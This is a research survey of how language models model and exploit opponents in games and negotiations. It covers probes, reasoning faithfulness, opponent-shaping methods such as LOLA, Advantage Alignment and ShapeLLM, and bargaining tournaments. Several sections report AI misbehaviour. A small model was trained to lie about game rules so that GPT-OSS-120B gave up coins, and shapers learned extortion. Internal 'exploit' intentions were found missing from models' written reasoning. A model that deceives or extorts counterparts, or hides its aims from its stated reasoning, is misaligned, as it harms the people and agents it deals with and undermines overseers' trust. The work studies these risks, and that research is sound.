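The opponent's belief here is its estimate of what the model will do next. GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 36 of 54 decisions (66.7%) when the prompt included its own estimate of that belief, and in 52 (96.3%) when the prompt included the true belief. Beliefs copied from other matches led to worse choices than the true ones, so the content of the belief mattered, not just the presence of an extra number.

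The true belief makes the problem much easier, though. If a hider expects the seeker to look in the shed, it will probably go to the house, and the seeker needs only that one inference to find it. The 54 decisions come from six ten-round matches, one for each combination of role and level, so they are not all independent. Since the matches were recordings, GPT-5.4's choices could not affect later rounds, and nobody knows how many more points the true beliefs would have earned it in live play.

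GPT-5.4 did much worse when it had to infer the belief. Its estimates in the 24 matches were off by about 16 points, whereas always answering 50% would have been off by 11. When the prompt contained the opponent's exact rules and starting state, the model calculated the opponent's next-move probability almost perfectly in 52 of 54 decisions, so the recursive arithmetic was not the obstacle. The record also held more information than GPT-5.4 extracted. A predictor trained on other matches against the same kinds of opponent had a typical forecast error of only 14 points, although that training gave it an advantage.

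### Information that models do not act on

Weaker models can play poorly even when the opponent's behavior is easy to infer. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play repeated two-option games against opponents that chose at random with fixed but hidden probabilities. They trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to estimate those probabilities from the LLM's internal activity just before it answered. The probe's estimates were more accurate than the ones the LLMs gave when asked. In about 95% of games, the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the LLM's own play.

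The models failed to use information in the prompt, but it is less clear that they had formed a belief about their opponent from it. Forecasting such an opponent well takes little more than counting its past moves, and Sobotka and colleagues found that a similar predictor trained directly on the record of play did almost as well as the probe. When the researchers altered the models' internal activity to represent a different opponent, play moved in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance, so the link from belief to action exists but is weak.

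The prompt may have made the models look worse than they are. They had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, and they were told that players might adapt, although these opponents never did. GPT-5.4 could reason before answering, and its opponents could not be identified by simple counting. These differences probably explain why GPT-5.4 struggled mainly to form a belief about its opponent, while the other models struggled mainly to act on theirs.

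### Following a belief through the reasoning

Researchers can interrupt a model's written reasoning to test what it has inferred so far. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B in 250 iterated prisoner's dilemmas, 50 against each of five scripted opponents. They cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it, in multiple-choice form, which opponent it was facing and whether it would cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model gave to each answer.

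In round 14 of one game against an always-cooperator, the model restated the prompt in its first ten sentences. In the next sentence, it wrote that the opponent had cooperated in almost every round, and the probability of "always cooperate" began to rise. That probability fluctuated while the model reread the history, then settled around sentence 34. The probability of defecting jumped within about five more sentences and stayed high to the end.

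The same pattern held across the 50 games against this script. The model's average probability of having identified the script correctly rose from 65% in rounds 1–10 to 98% in rounds 11–20 and 100% in rounds 21–30. Over the same rounds, its probability of exploiting the script by defecting rose from 60% to 92% and then 98%.

| Opponent | Correct identification: before, after reasoning | Probability of the best move: before, after |
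|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2%, 88% | 27%, 83% |
| Always defect | 91%, 96% | 34%, 94% |
| Random | 0%, 26% | 32%, 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10%, 21% | 41%, 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49%, 51% | 71%, 35% |

Reasoning helped against every scripted opponent except tit-for-tat, where it halved the probability that the model chose the best move. In 95% of the rounds in which the model ended with the wrong answer about tit-for-tat, it had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a strategy that always defects.

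Some of these errors were unavoidable. The prompt showed only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat looks the same as an always-defector. The model could still have tested its opponent by cooperating. With a 70% chance of another round, the test loses 1 point if the opponent never cooperates again, and gains about 3.7 points on average if the opponent is tit-for-tat and the model keeps cooperating, so it is worth trying if the chance of facing tit-for-tat is above about 21%. A model that has already ruled out tit-for-tat has no reason to run the test, and without the test it won't discover its mistake. Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that expressions of doubt became rarer as games went on, whether or not the model was right.

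### Whether the stated reasoning causes the move

The timing suggests that the belief guides the choice. Against an always-cooperator, the belief typically settled 40% of the way through the reasoning and the choice only at 98%. For all five scripts, changes in belief also predicted later changes in choice better than changes in choice predicted later changes in belief, although the difference was small for grim trigger. But reading the history might shift the belief quickly and the choice more slowly, without one affecting the other. The multiple-choice question might also have created a belief by suggesting the five possible answers.

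Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested causation more directly by deleting one sentence at a time and measuring how this changed the model's predictions of the words that followed. In the round-14 example, deleting the sentence about the opponent's consistent cooperation changed the predictions of the later sentences in which the belief settled. The researchers kept those later sentences as the model had written them, so the test shows that later text depends on earlier text, but not which move the model would have made if it had continued reasoning without the deleted sentence.

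A stronger test would be to change "this opponent always cooperates" to "this opponent copies my last move" in the model's written reasoning, let the model continue, and count how often it switches from defecting to cooperating. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) proposes much the same standard, treating written reasoning as more plausibly connected to a decision when targeted changes to it reliably alter the answer. Payne and Alloui-Cros rely on their models' written explanations to argue that models reason strategically, so their argument would also benefit from such a test.

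Even reasoning that influences the move may leave things out. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a method that translates a model's internal activity into the words it is disposed to produce. In 74% of all rounds, words like "exploit" appeared in this translation but not in the written reasoning. The criterion was lenient, since a word counted if it ranked among the top 20 candidates at any point in a long text. The researchers describe the beliefs as guiding the decision, not as its only cause.

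Results for one model and game may not carry over to others. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study of 12 open-weight models in which the measured faithfulness of written reasoning ranged from 40% to 90%. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which how much the reasoning influenced answers varied substantially between tasks.

### Adding an explicit model of the opponent

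Several groups have tried to improve play by making the agent describe its opponent before it moves. *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has GPT-4o draw a graph of how the opponent decides. The graph starts with direct links from everything the agent can observe to the opponent's action. After each round, the model suggests what the opponent might have been thinking, and a second call turns this into intermediate steps, such as an expectation that others will lower their bids. The steps that come up most often stay in the graph. To predict the opponent's next move, the model works through the graph in order, using examples of its earlier reasoning about that opponent that led to correct predictions.

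In one test, players chose a number from 1 to 100, and the one closest to 80% of the average won. SOM won an average of 53% of games across seven kinds of opponent, compared with 45% for a prompt that had the model reason through levels and 8% for GPT-4o with no special method. Cao and colleagues also tested SOM against an opponent that reasoned step by step, adding SOM's parts one at a time.

| Version | Prediction error | Win rate |
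|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 43.0% | 4% |
| With the initial graph | 30.4% | 19% |
| With intermediate steps | 27.1% | 51% |
| With rarely used steps removed | 26.9% | 54% |
| With saved examples (full SOM) | 25.3% | 61% |

Most of the improvement in prediction came from the initial graph, but most of the extra wins came from the intermediate steps. Better predictions therefore may not explain all the extra wins, and the intermediate steps may also have helped the agent choose its own number. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not verified the graph's causal links. Saving only successful predictions doesn't verify them, because a wrong explanation can lead to a correct prediction.

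In a complex game, an agent may recognise its opponent's strategy without knowing what beats it. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation*, trained a small neural network to predict which of two strategies would win in MicroRTS, a simple real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build units and fight. They described each strategy by six features, including the number of workers, the mix of units and whether to attack or defend. Qwen2.5-72B wrote 50 such strategies, and the researchers trained the network on 900 results from battles among 30 of them. During a game, the LLM infers the six features of the opponent's strategy from a summary of its actions. A program then searches for the strategy with the best predicted chance of beating it, and the LLM turns that strategy into a plan using hand-written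 tips.

The full system won 97% of its games on average, compared with 52% for the same LLM with only the tips. But these averages include the games between the two, all of which the full system won. Against the four kinds of opponent that both faced, the averages were 96% and 65%. The tips contributed more than the network. Against opponents that followed fixed strategies, the win rate fell from 92.5% to 85.3% without the network and to 55% without the tips.

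It is also unclear how much the system relied on recognising its opponent. Against opponents that the network had not trained on, the system won 95% of games when it had to recognise their strategies and 93% when Xu and colleagues supplied the true strategies. Recognition may have been very accurate, or the network may have recommended strategies that beat almost any opponent. Giving the system the description of a different opponent, as Xie and colleagues did with beliefs, would distinguish between these explanations.

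Negotiation allows too many possible replies to search them all, so the agent can simulate a few instead. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, first checked whether agents adapted without help. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained over the price of an item 20 times with access to the full history. In most pairings of prompts, the agent earned about as much in the last five deals as in the first five.

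Liu and colleagues' method adds a second LLM that reads the history and simulates the opponent. At each turn, the agent generates five strategies, writes a message for each, and plays out the rest of the negotiation against the simulated opponent. It then sends the message that led to the best simulated result. When the real opponent's response is uncertain, the second LLM is prompted to assume the outcome that favours the agent, which encourages the agent to try new approaches. The table shows gains over ordinary play, but Liu and colleagues do not specify the units.

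| Model and role | Choose among five messages without simulation | Simulate within one response | Simulate with a separate opponent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | +0.7 | +0.0 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, seller | +2.1 | +1.4 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3, buyer | +4.1 | +2.6 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3, seller | +18.1 | +11.1 | +18.5 |
| Llama 3.3, buyer | −1.8 | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.3, seller | +10.6 | +5.3 | +14.7 |

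The separate opponent model gave the largest gain in every row. As a seller, however, Qwen3 gained almost as much by judging five messages and picking one, so most of that improvement came from having alternatives. As a buyer, it gained more than twice as much with the opponent model as it did by judging alone. The differences for Claude as a seller are well within the reported uncertainty.

Liu and colleagues compared the message the stand-in ranked best with the one that worked best against the real opponent, and the two matched more often as the history grew. This is direct evidence that the stand-in learned about the opponent, which a higher score alone would not be. The method also kept working when the seller's costs changed before every negotiation, so the agent had not just memorised a good price. However, with four candidate messages, Gemini used about 11 times as many tokens (the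 chunks of text that a model processes) as in ordinary play. With ten, it used about 29 times as many for almost the same gain.

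## Opponents trained to exploit or steer a model

A trained opponent can beat a model without any explicit theory of how the model thinks. It plays thousands of games against the model, and training reinforces whatever earns it more. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) explains that this is easier than most multi-player learning problems because a player with a fixed strategy is a stable part of the learner's environment. In the paper's experiments, such opponents trained against frozen copies of Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Their average reward fell to about 0.25 units a round against Solly's more advanced versions. This is a minimum estimate of Solly's exploitability, since a better opponent might have earned more.

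### One round of Trust-and-Split

Piche and colleagues ran this kind of test on LLMs with their Trust-and-Split game, in which two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Suppose Alice's hand is rock and Bob's is scissors. Rock beats scissors, so each coin is worth 10 points to Alice and 1 to Bob. Neither player can see the other's hand. After exchanging messages, both request a number of coins at the same time. If the requests add up to more than ten, the program divides the coins in proportion to the requests.

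| What happens | Alice asks for | Bob asks for | Alice's points | Bob's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest and cooperate | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Bob is honest but greedy | 10 | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Bob lies and Alice believes him | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The program then reveals both hands and both requests, so Alice can retaliate in the next round.

Each player has the better hand about half the time. Two cooperators, who always let the better hand take everything, average 50 points a round each. Two greedy players, who always ask for all ten coins, average 27.5 each. When a greedy player faces a cooperator, the greedy player averages 52.5 and the cooperator 25. Playing greedily therefore raises a player's own average by only 2.5 points a round, whichever way the other player plays, but lowers the other player's average by 25.

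### How ordinary training drifts toward greed

That small gain is enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen the behavior that produces it. Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves. In each training step, a model plays a batch of games, including several with the same starting hands. The program compares each result with the average of the other games that had the same starting hands. The difference is called the advantage. Training makes the model's outputs in a game more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

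Every model ended up greedy in every game. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, all of them started with payoffs above the mutual-defection level and fell towards it. In Trust-and-Split, the Qwen models improved briefly before collapsing, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and became greedy without improving first. The trained agents told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins. They had no reason to lie, because the other agent would ask for everything regardless of the message.

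The drift happens because each learner treats the other as a fixed part of its environment, so its updates don't account for how it could teach the other to cooperate. The problem predates LLMs. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), Foerster, Chen and colleagues trained pairs of simple learners on a prisoner's dilemma in which each player lost 1 point a round for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. Over 50 runs, the learners averaged −1.98 points a round.

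Developers don't normally train models through competition in social dilemmas, so these results don't imply that commercial models have changed in the same way. *Coopshift* (2026) compares models trained on example answers with later versions also trained on preferences and rewards. In three of five games, the later versions cooperated more in single decisions but less in repeated play. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated less in both. The clearest change was a drop of about 10 percentage points in the later versions' lead in cooperation, and in most games the direction varied between model families. These changes were much milder than the collapse in Piche and colleagues' experiments.

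### A small model that learned to fool a larger one

Lying became useful when the opponent was a frozen model that might act on the lie. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct needed roughly 50 training steps to start exploiting GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 3,200 games if the listed batch size of 64 counts games.

The small model sometimes misstated the rules. When it had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, and that it therefore valued the coins more and GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. The last row of the table above shows what would happen if GPT-OSS-120B gave up all its coins. The small model would score 5 points more than if it had been greedy but honest, and GPT-OSS-120B would score 50 fewer.

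GPT-OSS-120B could have rejected the claim from the rules of rock, paper, scissors alone. In the example Piche and colleagues show, its reasoning covered arithmetic and did not consider whether its opponent was deceiving it. The model might detect this lie at a higher reasoning setting than the low one used in this test, but an opponent trained against that setting might find a different weakness.

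The same kind of false claim also worked against GPT-5 Nano, again at low effort. Exploitation began after about 150 steps, but cost and rate limits restricted the researchers to one training run, compared with three for GPT-OSS-120B. The GPT-5 Nano run took about 56 hours on a single graphics processor and cost about $300 in access fees, so a small group could afford this kind of attack.

Some of the small model's advantage may have come from practice. Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct against itself in six games, including Connect Four and Liar's Dice. The trained model averaged a 54.76% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, counting ties as half a win, without having trained against it. Skills learned in training also carried over to new opponents for the negotiator in *Instructing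 LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). But a false claim about the rules works only if the opponent accepts it, so in this case at least, the small model was exploiting a weakness and not just playing better. To find out how widespread the weakness is, researchers could test the trained model, without further training, against LLMs it has not played before.

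### Learning that anticipates the opponent's learning

Opponent shaping steers how the other side learns, in an attempt to avoid the drift to greed. Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, the best-known early method. Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be an agent's expected payoff, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the adjustable numbers that determine the agent's and the opponent's strategies. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), while a LOLA agent changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step. The agent can influence that step because the opponent learns from its own payoffs, which depend partly on the agent's strategy.

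In the prisoner's dilemma where pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly learned tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the ordinary learner −1.54. Both did better than two ordinary learners playing each other, but the LOLA agent gained more.

LOLA requires its opponent's parameters, or an estimate of them. It also assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner, which *COLA* (2022) points out is wrong when both sides use LOLA. The calculation requires second derivatives, which are noisy to estimate and hard to scale to an LLM.

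### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a simpler way to get a similar effect. They assume that the opponent tries to maximise its own payoff and chooses actions more often the better they pay. The agent can then steer the opponent by changing which actions pay. Their derivation reduces this to one extra term in the ordinary update, and they proved that LOLA's update contains a similar term. Piche and colleagues adapted the method to LLMs. The credit for the agent's output in turn *t* is:

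C*ₜ* = A*ₜ* + βγ × P*ₜ* × B*ₜ*, where P*ₜ* = γA*ₜ*₋₁ + γ²A*ₜ*₋₂ + …

- A*ₜ* is the agent's own advantage in turn *t*, which ordinary training uses alone.
- B*ₜ* is the opponent's advantage in the same turn.
- P*ₜ* adds up the agent's advantages in earlier turns and measures how well it has been doing.
- γ is a number below 1 that gives older turns less weight.
- β sets the strength of the extra term. At zero, the formula becomes ordinary training.

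Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and the agent had an advantage of +1 in each of the last two turns. Then P*ₜ* is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The agent then makes a generous move that loses it half a point and gains the opponent one, so A*ₜ* is −0.5 and B*ₜ* is +1. The credit is −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.71 × 1 = +1.04, so training makes the generous move more likely despite the agent's loss.

If the agent had instead done badly, with an advantage of −1 in each of those turns, P*ₜ* would be −1.71. The same generous move would get −0.5 − 1.54 = −2.04, and training would discourage it. The effect is reversed for greedy moves.

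| Move | Ordinary training | Agent has done well | Agent has done badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous (A = −0.5, B = +1) | −0.5 | +1.04 | −2.04 |
| Greedy (A = +0.5, B = −1) | +0.5 | −1.04 | +2.04 |

Much like a tit-for-tat player, the agent learns to be generous after good treatment and greedy after bad treatment, which gives the opponent a reason to treat it well.

The formula depends on how well the agent has done, whatever the reason, so a lucky hand could have the same effect as good treatment. Comparing games with the same starting hands removes much of this luck. In Trust-and-Split, agents averaged 41.3 points a round with each other under the full method, 27.0 without this comparison, and 29.0 without the extra term.

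Piche and colleagues found that a large β also lets agents increase the extra term by lowering their own advantages. This works when the agent has done badly and the opponent is doing badly too, because the term then multiplies two negative numbers and becomes positive. The researchers therefore used the smallest β that reliably prevented greed.

### How the reciprocating agents fared

The researchers trained eight Advantage Alignment agents from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also trained cooperators by rewarding each agent for the pair's total score, and defectors by ordinary training. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split, with the row player's score first.

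| Player | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 49.9, 49.9 | 17.5, 50.6 | 49.9 |
| Defector | 50.6, 17.5 | 27.5, 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 44.9, 37.1 | 26.2, 30.0 | 41.6 |

The Advantage Alignment agents lost little to defectors and still got most of the gains from cooperating with one another. They also took advantage of unconditional cooperators, but averaged 44.9 points against them, less than the 49.9 that cooperators earned from each other.

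In two of the eight training runs, the agents became greedy, which may explain most of that exploitation. If those two runs played like the trained defectors, the other six would have averaged about 43 points, while the cooperators playing against them got 44. The failed runs explain less in Split No-Comm, a related game without messages in which both players can see the values. The agents there averaged 134 points against unconditional cooperators, which got 102.7. The same correction for two greedy runs leaves a gap of about 17 points.

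Piche and colleagues then froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new opponents against them, as they had with GPT-OSS-120B. The opponents failed to exploit the agents and learned to cooperate, because cooperation was the best reply to a player that reciprocates. The comparison somewhat favours the Advantage Alignment agents, which had practised this game extensively, whereas GPT-OSS-120B had only its general training. The test also doesn't establish the worst case, since a different training method might find a weakness that this one missed.

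Detailed instructions to play tit-for-tat did not replace the training. They produced something like it in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in either splitting game, where the player has to decide what counts as cooperating.

The method is still fragile. Piche and colleagues trace the failed runs to a growing mismatch between the probabilities of the generated text and those used in training, after which the agents often stopped following the required format. A more basic problem may be that the method cannot restore cooperation between two fully greedy agents. Duque and colleagues proved that the extra term disappears at any Nash equilibrium, and mutual greed can be one.

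The method also failed on Olmo3 7B Instruct, whose output became malformed after roughly 400 steps in all three runs. The researchers had reused the same settings without tuning them for that model, so the failure may be fixable. Training also requires the other player's advantage values, which a developer has when it runs both sides but not when the opponent belongs to someone else. The experiments involved only two players, although *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the formula that sums over several opponents.

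### Steering a model between its updates

Opponent shaping can also benefit one side at the other's expense. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how an earlier method, M-FOS, learned extortion strategies like Press and Dyson's without anyone programming them in. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted that method to language models as ShapeLLM.

ShapeLLM lets one player, the shaper, learn more slowly than its opponent. Training proceeds in trials:

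1. The two models play 20 rounds, in five parallel games.
2. The opponent updates its weights to earn more in games like those.
3. They repeat this until they have played five sets of 20 rounds.
4. The shaper updates its weights once, to increase its total over all 100 rounds.

The shaper's prompt includes the last round's moves and a count of every outcome so far in the trial, so the shaper can respond to changes in the opponent's play. The shaper might lose points by cooperating in the first set but teach the opponent to cooperate in later sets. An ordinary learner's update would reflect only the lost points, but the shaper's update also includes the later gains.

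Garcia Segura and colleagues tested four games. In Stag Hunt, two players each choose stag or hare. Stag earns the most points, but only if both players choose it, while hare earns fewer but is safe. The table shows average points per round after training.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper, opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
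| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated often at first, then much less. It held that lower rate while the opponent kept cooperating, then reduced it further. The opponent ended with a tenth of what it would have earned by always defecting. In Chicken, the shaper refused to give way until the opponent learned to do so. In Stag Hunt, steering helped both sides because it moved them from hunting hares to hunting stags. When the shaper received an extra reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, it taught the opponent to cooperate and then kept cooperating itself.

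The shaper did about equally well against opponents that started out cooperating roughly 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of the current set of rounds did not produce the same advantage, so the shaper's advantage did not come from extra information alone.

The exploitation is surprisingly complete, though. An opponent earning 0.10 could do much better by defecting, and one that loses nearly every round of matching pennies would gain from almost any change. These opponents had probably settled into such fixed habits that they rarely tried the alternative, so they had little chance to learn that it was better. Opponents that experimented more might have escaped. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters, which answered with a single token and no reasoning. The experiments show that one LLM can steer another's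 training, but leave open how well this would work on a larger model that can reason about why it keeps losing.

### Frozen models and models that keep learning

An exploiter needs thousands of games to find a weakness in a frozen model, and the weakness then remains until the developer changes the model. Steering requires an opponent that keeps learning from its games with the player trying to steer it. In ShapeLLM, the opponent updated its weights after every 20 rounds, using only its games against one player.

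Most deployed LLMs are closer to the frozen case, since their weights don't change between releases. Anyone can download GPT-OSS-120B, train an opponent against it in private, and use that opponent the first time it meets an agent built on the same model. The agent's owner would see a single bad deal and have no record of the thousands of practice games that led to it. But a deployed agent may have private instructions, tools and spending limits that the practice copy lacks, so an exploit that works on the copy may fail on the agent.

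A model can also learn from past interactions when its developer uses them to train the next release. Foerster and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car operator that uses data from its fleet to train and deploy new versions. An LLM developer that trains on records of its agents' deals would create a similar loop. A single opponent would normally have far less influence than in ShapeLLM, because its games would be a small part of the training data.

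An agent can also learn without changing its weights. For example, an agent that keeps notes on past negotiations could bargain differently next time. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts updates to an agent's stored information as continual learning, alongside updates to its weights.

An opponent may also be able to steer this sort of adaptation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained a small network, not an LLM, to play the prisoner's dilemma against random memory-one strategies. It learned to recognise its opponent's strategy from the moves so far and switch to the best reply within the same game. The researchers then froze its weights and trained a second network against it. The second network learned extortion, using the first network's adaptation to push it into cooperating on unequal terms.

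When Weis and colleagues trained two of these extortioners against each other, each made the other more cooperative. Networks that trained against a mixture of fixed strategies and other learners also ended up cooperating. When the researchers told the networks at the start whom they faced, or removed the fixed strategies, the networks ended in mutual defection. The ability to adapt therefore exposed a frozen network to extortion, but it also helped networks escape mutual defection while they were still learning.

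## Negotiation with different counterparts

In most of the games discussed so far, both players know the payoffs, and an opponent can only choose moves. Negotiators usually keep their limits private and can write whatever they like, so an opponent can also mislead, plead or threaten. *PieArena* (2026), which draws on 167 human negotiation sessions at an elite business school and over 25,000 sessions between agents, finds that frontier agents negotiate at the level of MBA students. The terms an agent gets still depend heavily on its opponent.

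### One deal in numbers

Suppose a seller won't take less than $60 for a used bicycle, and a buyer won't pay more than $100. These limits are their reservation prices. The $40 difference is the surplus, the total value a deal can create. At a price of $75, the buyer gains $25, or 62.5% of the surplus, and the seller gains $15. If the buyer's limit were $50, no price would suit both sides and they should walk away.

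Economists represent the cost of delay with a discount factor, the fraction of a deal's value that remains after each round of delay. If the factor is 0.9 for both sides, the $75 deal is worth a combined $40 to them in round one but 0.81 × $40 = $32.40 in round three.

Delay also affects the price. Suppose a buyer values the item at $100, has a discount factor of 0.4 and expects to pay $75 in the next round. Waiting is worth 0.4 × $25 = $10 to the buyer, so it would do equally well by paying $90 now. A patient seller who knows this can hold out for a higher price.

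### A tournament of buyers and sellers

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models bargain over the prices of 600 products. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The seller posted a price first, and the two sides then exchanged messages and binding offers for up to ten rounds. Neither side lost anything by delaying. The table covers the 400 products for which a profitable deal was possible and gives each model's average percentage of the surplus.

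| Model | Buyer, completed deals | Buyer, failed deals count as 0 | Seller, completed deals | Seller, failed deals count as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2 | 46.3 | 77.0 | 73.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 43.4 | 72.6 | 66.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 35.1 | 33.1 | 49.6 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1 | 32.1 | 57.7 | 54.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3 | 21.0 | 57.6 | 54.7 |

Yale University promoted what appears to be this analysis in December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). The five models were more than a year old by then.

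OpenAI's o3 got the largest share in both roles and also completed the most deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, compared with about twice for the other models, and then made large concessions. Bergemann and colleagues attribute its success to this pattern, which they describe as a way to discover how much each buyer will pay. But five models are too few to separate the effect of a high opening from everything else o3 did better. The prompt also recommended aggressive openings and gradual concessions, so the ranking partly reflects how well each model followed that advice.

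Gemini 2.5 Flash was the weakest buyer. It conceded fastest in the deals it completed, which fits Bergemann and colleagues' description of it as accommodating. But it also completed only 86.4% of the possible deals, the lowest rate of any buyer, which accommodation can't explain. The concession measure excludes failed negotiations, where Flash may have behaved quite differently.

An agent's result depended about as much on its opponent as on its own model. Buyers' shares ranged from 11.6%, when Flash bought from o3, to 61.8%, when o3 bought from DeepSeek. When o3 played itself, the seller got 67.7%, so even the strongest buyer did badly against the strongest seller.

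### Agreeing to a loss

For the other 200 products, the seller's cost was above the buyer's limit, so any deal would lose money for at least one side. GPT-4.1 agreed to sell below cost in 11.5% of these negotiations when o3 was the buyer. Its average across all five buyers was 2.3%, exactly a fifth of that, so all 23 of its losing sales were to o3. By the same calculation, all 19 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losing sales were also to o3, so a test without o3 would have found no losing sales by either seller.

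Weaker models also accept losing deals from opponents no stronger than themselves. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had copies of the same model negotiate with each other. The least capable models in the study signed contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for flagships. All the models had instructions to reject such contracts. Liang and Xu recommend automatically checking that a deal is profitable before a weak model can accept it. This check would also have stopped the sales to o3.

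### When delay is expensive

Liang and Xu studied a supply chain in which a buyer and a seller negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. Both sides know the seller's cost, the retail price and each other's discount factors, and they have ten rounds to agree. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations. The researchers compared the models' play with an equilibrium in which each side draws the right conclusions from the other's offers.

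In the main experiment, where each model played itself, the agents agreed 98.9% of the time and secured 95.4% of the possible surplus before counting delay. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium.

| | Rounds | Surplus before delay | Surplus after delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |
| Flagship models | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Mid-tier models | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
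| Baseline models | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |

The agents lost between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus to delay alone, depending on the discount factors. Inefficient contracts and failed negotiations brought the total loss to between 25% and 39%.

Liang and Xu conclude that capability governs how much value agents create, but their data support this only when delay doesn't reduce the surplus. The flagship models found better contracts but lost the advantage by taking longer to agree. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, needed 3.75 rounds and kept only 50.8% of the surplus after delay, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst buyer in the Yale tournament, needed 2.45 rounds and kept 79.3%. Settling quickly helps when delay destroys value, but it hurts an agent that could wait without penalty for an opponent who is still willing to concede.

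The models took fewer rounds when delay reduced the buyer's payoff more. They took 3.39 rounds when both discount factors were 0.9 and 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4, but 2.63 is still about twice the equilibrium number. It is less clear whether the loss would matter to a real company, because an exchange between agents takes seconds. Liang and Xu treat the discounted results as a stress test, not as an estimate of what companies would lose.

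### Who gets the surplus

Of the factors the experiment varied, the discount factors explained 90% of the variation in how the agents divided the surplus. A company might therefore tell its agent to bargain as if the company were more patient than it is. In this experiment, though, each agent was given the other's discount factor. An opponent in a real negotiation would have to infer the agent's patience from its behavior, and might not believe a claim of patience.

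How the surplus was split also depended on which models were negotiating. When each model played itself, the buyer got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. In games between flagships, Gemini 3 Pro got 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Qwen3-Max got only 27% as a seller. Swapping the roles of two flagships from different developers changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points.

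Liang and Xu conclude that a model's developer is a more reliable predictor of who gains than its capability is. Three developers are weak evidence for this, especially since the buyer's share ranged from 53% to 91% among Alibaba's three models. The matches between developers also used only one model from each, and a different Alibaba model might have sold much better. These matches still show that a highly capable model can do badly against particular opponents.

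Within one model family, the stronger model had an advantage, mainly because the weaker one sold badly. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the surplus and a GPT-5-mini buyer got slightly less, 35.2%. Against a GPT-5-mini seller, the GPT-5.2 buyer got about 52%.

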